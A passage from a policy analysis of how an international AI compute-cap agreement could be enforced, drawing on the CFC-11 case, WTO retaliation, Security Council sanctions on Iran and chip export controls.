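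Within weeks, reporters from *The New York Times* and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, spoke to Chinese foam manufacturers. This narrowed down the source further than was possible with atmospheric data. Several manufacturers freely said that they used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. The campaign group found 18 companies using it in ten provinces.

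A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) showed how much of the increase came from China. The researchers used two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 readings spike when polluted air passes over. The spikes had grown since 2012. The researchers used computer models and weather data to simulate how the pollution travels and work out which regions it must have come from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The main sources were Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them.

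Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019). The researchers could not locate the rest because much of the world is too far from a suitable monitoring station. They thought the likely cause was new production, because leaks from old foam could hardly have risen so quickly.

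The pressure on China came from scientists, campaigners and the press. In November 2018 the parties asked for more data and urged everyone to act against illegal production, without singling out China. No party seems to have filed a formal complaint, and the meeting neither cautioned China nor suspended its rights under the treaty.

Only Chinese authorities punished anyone. Inspectors visited more than 1,100 foam companies in 2018 and closed several illegal production sites. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang fined a company 700,000 yuan for using about 850 tonnes of CFC-11 and sent its legal representative to prison for ten months.

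Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) used data from the same two stations and found that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019. This was about 10,000 tonnes less than its yearly average for 2014–2017 and probably less than before the illegal production began. The crackdown may not explain the whole drop, because emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had started to fall a year or two earlier, so some factories may have cut production before the scandal broke.

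The violation took five years to expose and little more than one to end. For compute, the detection would be harder to replicate than the crackdown, because CFC-11 drifted across the sea to instruments that China did not control, while a training run releases nothing that a station in South Korea could measure. Atmospheric monitoring has limits too. For HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the protocol now covers, scientists infer emissions 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year higher than they can account for, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the parties' technical panel has found no new source to explain the gap.

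The Chinese government also had little reason to protect the culprits. They were mostly small foam makers saving money by using a banned chemical that had legal substitutes, and China had earlier accepted $150 million from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC factories. The case is encouraging evidence that rules can be enforced against companies that cheat against their government's wishes, but it is almost no evidence about enforcement against a laboratory that its government has told to cheat.

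### Do states need help or penalties?

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that penalties matter less to treaties than most people suppose, because states join treaties when they want what the treaties provide, and generally try to comply. When they fail, the usual reasons are vague rules, a lack of money or skilled officials, and the time it takes to change an economy. Sanctions are expensive for the states that impose them, and those states use them rarely and often unfairly. Chayes and Chayes preferred reporting, discussion and technical help, an approach much like the ozone procedure.

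The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may only show that most treaties require very little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so a larger penalty is needed to deter them. If governments sign only shallow treaties that they can keep without penalties, studies of existing treaties will suggest that penalties are unnecessary, but this would not show that a deep treaty could work without them.

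The early record of the ozone procedure favours Chayes and Chayes's view. Victor found in *The Early Operation of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996) that the procedure had contributed significantly to the protocol's success in its first six years, largely by managing individual cases.

The Montreal Protocol's hardest case was Russia, a nuclear power with its own CFC factories. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it could not stop production on time. The parties made further aid depend on Russia reporting data each year and making progress, and limited where it could export its CFCs, despite Russia's objections. They did not suspend its rights under the treaty. Western governments then helped pay to close the factories, and production ended in 2000, almost five years late.

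Either side of the debate can cite this case, because Russia got money instead of punishment but could lose the money if it made no progress. More importantly for AI, Russia wanted to comply but was too poor to do so quickly. The United States and China could easily afford to comply with a compute cap. If either cheated, it would be because it expected to gain from an AI lead, and technical assistance would not change that. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument therefore applies better to violations by the two powers, since a compute cap would be about as deep as a treaty can get. Assistance makes more sense for a smaller country that lacks inspectors or can't track the chips in its data centres.

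### Outcasting

*Outcasting*, by the Yale law professors Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), offers a broader account of enforcement without police. They point out that medieval Iceland had laws but no officials to carry them out. Its courts declared an offender an outlaw, and other people then refused to deal with him. They call this outcasting, which means denying "the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". In a shorter version, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), they distinguish outcasting from simple shaming.

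They classify outcasting by five features, which differ a good deal between treaties. The table includes CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species.

| | Must states take part? | Is there a ruling first? | Does the penalty copy the violation? | Must it be proportionate? | Do uninjured states join in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a broken treaty | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| WTO | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
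| CITES | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Resuming AI development in response to a violation belongs in the top row because the penalty copies the violation. Hathaway and Shapiro explain why some treaties can't use this kind of penalty. Releasing more CFCs to punish a violation would further damage the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol withdraws trade instead. A treaty may have to create a trading benefit before anyone can withdraw it.

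Treaties that let states penalise violations that did not harm them usually require a ruling first, because otherwise any state could restrict a rival's trade on a pretext. Under CITES, members turn away a shipment that lacks the right permit without waiting for a ruling, because there is little to dispute. A compute agreement could also skip the ruling when the facts are plain, so that every supplier stopped deliveries at once if a party shut out inspectors.

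### Retaliation through the WTO

The WTO has the most developed procedure for deciding how large a trade penalty should be. Suppose the United States charges unlawful duties on Chinese goods. China first has to negotiate, then ask a panel of experts for a ruling. If China wins and the United States does not change its duties within a reasonable time, the WTO cannot make the United States pay, but China can ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising its own duties on American goods.

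The accused state can't veto a WTO ruling or the retaliation that follows. Until 1995, trade rules required everyone's consent to a ruling, including the loser's. Now WTO members approve a ruling or a request to retaliate unless all of them, including the state that made the request, agree to reject it. A compute agreement with the same rule would remove the veto that severely weakens MIRI's two-member Council, provided that someone independent had made the ruling first.

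Retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. To measure the harm, arbitrators estimate how much more the winning country would have exported if the losing country had complied. If China sells the United States $100 million of steel pipe a year under an unlawful duty and would sell $130 million under a lawful one, it may block $30 million of American trade a year until the violation ends.

China has won two such awards against the United States. In November 2019 arbitrators allowed it about $3.58 billion a year over the way American officials calculated anti-dumping duties, which are charges on imports sold at unfairly low prices. The arbitrators estimated the lost trade with an economic model that replaced the unlawful duties with lawful ones. China had asked for about $7 billion. In January 2022, in a dispute over American duties meant to offset Chinese subsidies, arbitrators allowed it $645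 million a year. China had originally asked for $2.4 billion, and the United States had proposed at most $106 million.

The first case took almost six years from China's complaint to the award, and the second almost ten. There is no public sign that China has used either award. The larger one was worth less than 1 per cent of what China sold to the United States in 2018. By then each country had put tariffs on most of the other's goods without waiting for the WTO. China's tariffs covered about $110 billion of American exports.

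The procedure has since become weaker. The United States accused the WTO's Appellate Body of exceeding its powers and blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the body has had too few to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. The United States did this in October 2020, after a panel ruled against its tariffs on China. The European Union, China and other members have set up a substitute appeals process among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

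WTO rules also let a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", for example in wartime or another international emergency. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could check whether there really was an emergency. The United States insists that each government decides this for itself, and in January 2023 it appealed rulings that rejected its security argument for tariffs on steel and aluminium. It made the same argument when China complained to the WTO about American chip controls.

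The WTO's national security exception would help a state that wanted to penalise a breach of a compute agreement. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, it could plead national security with little risk from the WTO. China could do the same if it withheld something from the United States. But if the compute agreement contained a similar exception, a violator could also plead national security, probably sincerely, to justify its training run.

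### A club for chips

Both MIRI drafts would reserve chip sales for members. Under the notes to the earlier draft, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, members would normally approve chip sales to each other but would be more careful with the machines that make chips. A chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country could join, build factories with imported machines, then leave and keep producing chips. Outsiders could still rent supervised chips in member countries, though members could forbid that too.

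Exclusion would badly hurt a country without a chip industry. If the members' compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, an excluded country that started with 10 per cent of the world's compute would have less than 3 per cent after a year. Hardly any country other than China could make the missing chips itself.

China is in a different position because it already makes AI chips and can't freely buy the best American ones. Hathaway and Shapiro note that outcasting had little power over Burma's military government because it was already so isolated that other states had few benefits left to withdraw. The United States would have to sell China more chips than it does now before China would fear losing its membership. But if China then cheated, it would keep the chips it had bought and could finish a forbidden training run before the lack of new deliveries mattered much.

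Renting out chips would partly solve this problem. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that outcasting works without force when the outcasting states can withdraw a benefit by doing nothing, but is weaker when it depends on the outcast obeying an order. If Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia or Texas, the owners could cut off their access within minutes. China probably would not rely on foreign data centres for its most important work, but it might accept them for some commercial services.

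Excluding the United States would be harder still. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory do great damage to American AI by withholding chips and chip-making machines, but both depend on the United States for their security. Hathaway and Shapiro describe how Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over online gambling. Arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but it had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. Antigua relied on the United States for defence and for 58 per cent of its imports. Taiwan's position is safer in one respect, because the United States needs its chips, but it could lose far more than Antigua if American protection ended.

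The size of the penalty is another difficulty. WTO retaliation covers only the injured state's continuing yearly losses, not the trade it lost before the award, so a government that breaks the rules and eventually complies keeps what it gained in the meantime. This is tolerable in a dispute over steel pipe, because the injured exporters can sell again when the duty is lowered and arbitrators can calculate their losses.

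Proportionate trade penalties could not undo a decisive lead in AI. The injured state's loss might include its security or its independence, and a rival that stopped cheating would still have the model it had trained. Proportionate penalties are also too small to deter secret violations. If the violator gains as much as the victim loses and is caught only half the time, the expected penalty is half of its gain. In Gan's model, a successful breakout is worth 3.2 to a country and compliance 2.5, so exclusion from trade would have to reduce the violator's payoff by more than 0.7, over a quarter of the value of complying. The other states would also have to maintain the exclusion against a country that had just become much more powerful than they were.

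Compensation would suit smaller breaches better. If a party declared a data centre three months late, or ran a model slightly over the limit and then deleted it, the agreement could reduce that party's chip imports by a fixed amount for each month of delay or each excess FLOP. Governments would find this easier to impose than a complete ban, and they would have less reason to ignore small violations than if their only response were too severe.

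## Iran's nuclear programme: Security Council sanctions and the veto

Once the UN Security Council finds a threat to peace, Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order all 193 UN members to stop selling goods to a country, freeze its assets or turn away its officials. The ozone and WTO treaties, by contrast, can't require states that never joined them to apply trade penalties. A Council decision to impose sanctions needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The Council has imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, after inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported their findings there.

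### From an inspector's report to a sanction

Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. Like every party without nuclear weapons, it must let the IAEA check its nuclear material under a safeguards agreement. Its inspectors measure uranium, check cameras and seals, and report to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member countries decide by majority, with no veto, whether a country has broken its agreement. If they find a breach, under the agency's statute the Board "shall report the non-compliance" to the Security Council and the General Assembly. However, ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the Board has a good deal of freedom over when to report.

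The IAEA began investigating allegations of secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002 (Kerr, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2014). Its inspectors found undeclared efforts to enrich uranium and separate plutonium. In September 2005, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance but delayed reporting it to the Security Council, which left room for further negotiations (Squassoni, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2005). Iran resumed enrichment research in January 2006, and the Board voted to report it a few weeks later.

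| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | IAEA Board | Finds Iran in non-compliance |
| 4 February 2006 | IAEA Board | Votes to report Iran to the Security Council |
| 31 July 2006 | Security Council | Resolution 1696 demands that Iran suspend enrichment |
| 23 December 2006 | Security Council | Resolution 1737 bans sales of enrichment equipment and freezes some assets |
| 24 March 2007 | Security Council | Resolution 1747 bans Iranian arms exports |
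| 3 March 2008 | Security Council | Resolution 1803 adds travel bans and trade restrictions |
| 9 June 2010 | Security Council | Resolution 1929 bans sales of heavy weapons to Iran |
| 14 July 2015 | Iran and six powers | Agree on the nuclear deal |
| 20 July 2015 | Security Council | Resolution 2231 endorses the deal |
| 16 January 2016 | Security Council | UN sanctions end under the deal |

The first sanctions came fifteen months after the Board's finding. Russia and China voted for all four sanctions resolutions, but only after narrowing them. The first, for example, let Russia keep building Iran's power reactor at Bushehr.

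The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) credits UN and other sanctions with "evident success" in slowing Iran's programme, but adds that Iran kept improving its ability to make material for a bomb. Iran had 164 centrifuges running in its first enrichment cascade in 2006 and about 19,000 installed by 2013. Measures outside the Council probably did more than the Council's sanctions to bring Iran to negotiate. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for that oil. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013.

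### How snapback got round the veto

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. Resolution 2231 dealt with this through a procedure called snapback, in which the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto would bring them back.

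1. A government that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one, the Council's president must.
3. If the draft wins nine votes and no permanent member vetoes it, the sanctions stay lifted.
4. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return when the 30 days end, without another vote.

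If fourteen members wanted to keep the sanctions lifted and France did not, France could veto the resolution and the sanctions would return. Russia could not prevent this with its own veto, because the only resolution before the Council would be the one to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China agreed to this arrangement when they voted for Resolution 2231 in 2015.

A state could trigger snapback without proving a violation to the Council, but it had to be a participant in the deal. The United States had left in May 2018, and when it tried to use snapback in August 2020, the other participants said it no longer had the right. In September it announced that the sanctions were back, but the UN Secretary-General refused to act because of the dispute. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

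Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants in the nuclear deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the snapback clause was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, and only four members supported it. A week later Russia and China proposed delaying the matter until 18 April 2026, and Middle East Eye reported nine votes against and two abstentions. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Both drafts fell well short of the nine votes needed to pass, so the Western vetoes did not affect the outcome. But Iran's supporters knew from the start that winning more votes would not have helped, because the Western permanent members could veto either draft.

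### Sanctions without a committee

Russia and China have never accepted the result. In a letter of 18 October 2025, they and Iran argued that the three European governments had "ceased to perform" their side of the deal and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. The first complaint has some basis, because in October 2023 the Europeans kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift, on the ground that Iran had broken it first. But Resolution 2231 did not limit snapback to governments that had met all their own commitments, and the Europeans, unlike the Americans in 2020, had not left the deal.

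The legal argument has had practical consequences because UN sanctions need people to run them. A committee of Council members is supposed to oversee the sanctions on Iran, and a panel of experts to investigate violations. The committee can't work because the Council's members have not agreed on a chair. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed an American draft resolution, supported by eleven members, to extend the panel's mandate.

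They have been less able to prevent discussion, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* records that the Council overruled them by 11 votes to 2 when they objected to a meeting on the Iran sanctions in March 2026. The meeting went ahead, but the committee still had no chair.

Britain says the sanctions bind every UN member, and the European Union restored its own sanctions within two days of snapback. Russia and China act as if the UN sanctions did not exist. The United States accuses Russia of violating them by buying Iranian ballistic missiles, according to an editorial from VOA, the American government's broadcaster. China could also keep buying Iranian oil without breaking the UN sanctions, which have never banned it. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On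 Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) says Western governments might set up their own monitoring team, as they did for North Korea after Russia vetoed the panel of experts there in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence but could not make Russia or China act on it.

### The strikes of June 2025 and what inspectors lost

Israel and the United States used force against Iran before the Europeans used snapback. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance again, this time for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, before the Board had reported the finding to the Security Council. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating.

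The bombing also ended most inspections. The IAEA stopped its work when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, according to its report of 13 November 2026. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium.

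Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it can't verify this. Inspectors have never seen another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the agency in 2025. The agency is increasingly concerned about this plant, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

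A new war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces bombed nuclear sites again. On 9 September, fifteen months after its finding and after three postponements, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, though both had voted to report Iran in February 2006. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the new referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block whatever the West proposed next (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). When the Council met on 27 October, Russia's ambassador argued that it had no procedural grounds even to discuss the matter, according to El Balad.

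In November the agency reported that it could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material. In the previous quarter, its inspectors had visited only the undamaged reactor at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador to the agency had said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association, 2026, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*). Western governments reply that there is no technical obstacle. An Iranian deputy foreign minister has since said that inspectors may not return to the damaged sites until the war ends for good, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

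The strikes may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme so far. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to rebuild the damaged facilities. But the strikes did not bring Iran back under inspection, and they left the agency knowing less about the programme than before.

An attack on data centres could also cause inspectors to lose track of the chips, and there would be less time to restore inspections. By November 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency had gone about seventeen months without a full view of Iran's uranium. If inspectors lost sight of 100,000 H100s for that long, the owner could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP every month and hide the resulting models on a few hard drives, which are easier to conceal than uranium. Bombing might destroy the chips, but the attacker could never be sure it had destroyed every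 copy of a model.

### If the accused were the United States or China

The nuclear treaty requires Iran to accept inspections, but it exempts the United States and China, which it recognises as nuclear powers. Both have volunteered to let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites, though the United States can exclude any that matter to its national security. The agency therefore has decades of experience pressing weaker states for access, but almost none pressing the United States or China.

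Suppose a compute agreement gave the United States and China the same duties as Iran, with a similar agency to inspect them. The agency's inspectors report 10,000 undeclared chips in the Guizhou smelter, its board finds China in violation, and the case goes to the Security Council. The United States proposes a ban on selling chips to China. Fourteen members vote for it, but China vetoes it. If the chips were in Texas, the United States could veto sanctions against itself in the same way.

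To keep states from judging their own case, Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully. The rule doesn't cover votes on sanctions, and the Council has seldom insisted on it even where it applies.

In 1986 Nicaragua asked the Security Council to enforce a court judgment against the United States, a permanent member. That June the International Court of Justice had ruled in *Nicaragua v. United States* that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels against the Nicaraguan government and mining the country's harbours. The court ordered it to stop and to pay compensation. The United States, which had walked out of the proceedings the year before, ignored the judgment. On 28 October the United States vetoed a Council resolution calling for full compliance, which eleven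 members had supported while Britain, France and Thailand abstained.

The General Assembly made the same call six days later, by 94 votes to 3. The United States continued to fund the rebels and never paid compensation. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped its claim.

The resolution that the United States vetoed only requested compliance with a court judgment and contained no sanctions. The judgment came from the UN's highest court after two years of proceedings, so the facts were about as well established as they could be. Better evidence from chip inspectors would not overcome a veto either, although it might persuade governments to act outside the Council.

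### Three ways round the veto

#### A snapback clause

Snapback worked against Iran because the Council had already imposed sanctions that could return. It has imposed none on the United States or China. To copy the mechanism, the Council would have to adopt dormant sanctions against both countries along with the compute agreement. Both would have to let that resolution pass, and neither could later use its veto to stop the sanctions from taking effect.

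If China then hid a training run, the United States would notify the Council. The Council would vote on keeping the sanctions dormant, the United States would veto the draft, and after 30 days every UN member would be legally required to apply the sanctions. China could do the same to the United States. If the agreement copied the Iranian model, either power could do this on a pretext, because the accuser would only have to believe that there was a violation. Requiring the inspection agency to find a violation first would prevent the most obvious abuse, but each power would then fight for control of the agency's board.

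The 30-day period would also need to be shorter, because a violator could finish a large training run in that time. A few days might be enough if the governments had already argued about the evidence elsewhere.

A bigger difficulty is getting other countries to apply the sanctions. Russia and China have stopped the UN from supervising the sanctions on Iran, even though neither depends on Iran. China is the largest trading partner of more than a hundred countries, and many of them would welcome a legal argument for ignoring sanctions against it. The founding resolution could at least appoint the committee's chair and experts in advance, so that nobody could block them later. It could also limit the sanctions to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Then only a handful of supplier governments would have to comply, and China would find it harder to split them from the rest.

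Snapback could only punish Iran, which was another gap that a compute agreement would need to close. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, Resolution 2231 gave Iran no comparable remedy. Iran responded by exceeding the deal's limits on its nuclear programme, beginning in July 2019. China would be unlikely to accept an agreement that could penalise only one side, and so, presumably, would the United States.

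#### The General Assembly

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can't order states to impose sanctions. Since 2022 it has had to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto. It met on 1 October 2026 after the veto on the Iran panel. The debate ended with a promise to send the Council a summary, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

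The Assembly can recommend sanctions as well as debate. In May 1951, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, it recommended that states stop sending weapons, oil and other strategic goods to China. The United States and its allies complied, but the Soviet Union did not, and the war lasted another two years. A recommendation like this puts little pressure on unwilling governments, but it helps willing ones justify taking part, as a collective finding under a compute agreement might.

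#### A coalition without the Council

Governments can also impose sanctions together without the Council's approval, as they did in 2022 against Russia, a permanent member. On 25 February, Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. Within days the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others had frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted sales of chips to Russia.

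A coalition can act faster than the Council did over Iran, and an accused power can't veto its decisions. The coalition can compel companies and banks within its members' jurisdictions. It can also put pressure on outsiders that need its members' markets, but it can't impose a legal duty on them. India and China bought more Russian oil after a coalition sanctioned Russia in 2022, and Russia kept fighting. A coalition against a Chinese AI project would have a better chance if it acted before the chips were delivered, since the best chips come from few suppliers, most of them based in countries allied with the United States.

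A coalition against the United States is harder to imagine. Britain, France and Germany opposed the American withdrawal from the Iran deal, and in 2019 they set up a company, INSTEX, to let European firms trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods, and closed in 2023. Most European firms would not risk losing access to the American market and the dollar. If these governments could not protect their own companies' trade from American sanctions, they are unlikely to sanction the United States over a prohibited training run. China might act, but it would have to rely mostly on its own leverage.

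### A weaker third state

The Council is much more useful if the United States and China agree. Suppose a Gulf monarchy that never joined the compute agreement let a foreign company train a forbidden model on its territory. The monarchy would not have violated the agreement, but the Council could still act, because it can respond to anything it considers a threat to peace. In 2004, it required every country, including those that had not joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to pass laws to keep these weapons from terrorists.

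Washington and Beijing could then propose a ban on selling chips to the monarchy. They would need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. If all five permanent members agreed, the Council could act quickly. It imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and it sanctioned North Korea five days after its first nuclear test in 2006. Nobody seriously disputed the facts in either case, so the Council would probably take longer to respond to a training run that the host denied. Taiwan isn't a UN member and would have no formal duty to comply, but it would very likely follow a ban that both Washington and Beijing supported.

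Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty also allows an appeal to the Council, expect that a determined coalition led by the two powers could bring other AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work. But North Korea built nuclear weapons even though China and Russia voted for every round of UN sanctions on it between 2006 and 2017. In May 2022 both vetoed a further round. A Gulf state can't make its own advanced chips, whereas North Korea could mine its own uranium, so sanctions imposed before a large delivery of chips could stop the project. The two powers could also threaten the company's business elsewhere.

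The two powers would have to keep cooperating for as long as the penalty lasted. They voted together on Iran in 2006 but opposed each other in 2026, mainly because their wider relationship had deteriorated. A compute agreement would give both a reason to stop outsiders from overtaking them, but that reason would be weaker if the outsider were a close partner of one of them, or if one suspected the other of using the outsider to evade the agreement.

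### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said the next month that he favoured the idea. The IAEA is a useful model for inspection. An agency with its own experts could track chips from the factory to the data centre and give governments a common set of facts. Its board could also reach a finding over the objections of great powers, as the IAEA's did in September 2026.

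The IAEA can do very little to punish violators. Its statute lets it cut a violator's technical aid, ask for the return of equipment it has supplied, and suspend the violator's membership privileges. In 2007 its Board suspended more than twenty aid projects in Iran, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Governments imposed all the serious penalties, either through the Security Council or outside it.

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore work best against a weaker third state, because the two powers could agree in the Council to act on its report. If the report accused one of the two powers, that power would veto any penalty. The agency also could not restrain a great power that wanted to punish another state. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and less than two weeks later the United States invaded.

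The agency would have more effect on Washington and Beijing if its findings triggered penalties that both had accepted beforehand, without a further vote. For example, a report that a party had shut out inspectors could trigger a halt in suppliers' chip deliveries. The agreement should also require the agency's board to decide within a few days. The IAEA's Board took fifteen months to pass on its finding about Iran, partly out of a reasonable wish to give diplomacy a chance. Uranium enrichment is slow enough for governments to wait, but a large training run could be over before the board's next quarterly meeting.

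## Chip and rare-earth export controls: what governments can already withhold

A few governments could halt chip deliveries to a violator immediately, without a Security Council vote or an inspection agency's report. They would use export controls, which are national rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or require a licence for it. The United States has applied such controls to China's AI industry since October 2022, and China has responded with controls on minerals that American factories need. Neither country was enforcing an AI agreement, but their four years of experience show fairly well what such penalties can do to a great power.

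### Who supplies each step

An AI chip depends on companies in at least five countries. Nvidia, in California, designs more of the world's AI chips than any other company, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. TSMC prints the chips' finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it running without delays. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025.

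| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan; the United States, through its tools |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands; the United States, through parts |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
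| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Refined rare earths | Chinese companies | China |

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan began to require licences for some older equipment too. American pressure strongly influenced these decisions. Washington also has direct leverage over ASML, because a factory in San Diego makes the light sources for its machines. Even so, ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

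China makes its own AI chips, but they are weaker and there are too few of them. Huawei designs the best ones. SMIC, a Shanghai company, makes them with older lithography machines, which need more steps to print the same pattern and spoil more chips. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Even if each one matched an H100, which is probably generous, that output would equal 15 per cent of the compute Google alone owned at the end of 2025.

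### How American rules reach a factory in Taiwan

The United States can order its own companies to stop selling. To stop a Taiwanese or Korean company, it relies on the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology. The rule has several versions for different goods and buyers, and since October 2022 one has covered AI chips bound for China. TSMC therefore needs American permission to sell such a chip to a Chinese customer, even if the design is entirely Chinese.

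The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rule to more chipmaking machines in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A listed type of machine can now need an American licence if it meets any of these conditions:

1. It is the direct product of listed American technology or software.
2. It comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology.
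3. It contains a part, such as a control chip, from a factory of that kind.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that every chip factory uses at least one American tool, so a single chip inside a chipmaking machine is normally enough to bring the machine under US export controls. A Korean company that designed its own etching machine and put one Taiwanese control chip in it could need US permission to sell the machine to a blacklisted Chinese factory. Machines from the Netherlands and Japan are largely exempt because those governments can impose their own controls.

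BIS can restrict exports without anyone else's agreement or proof of a violation. Its 2024 rule took effect the day it was announced, though companies had until the end of the month to comply with most of it. By contrast, the Security Council took fifteen months to sanction Iran after inspectors reported their findings. Foreign companies obey BIS mainly because it could otherwise cut them off from American machines, software and spare parts.

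### Fines, prosecutions and smuggling

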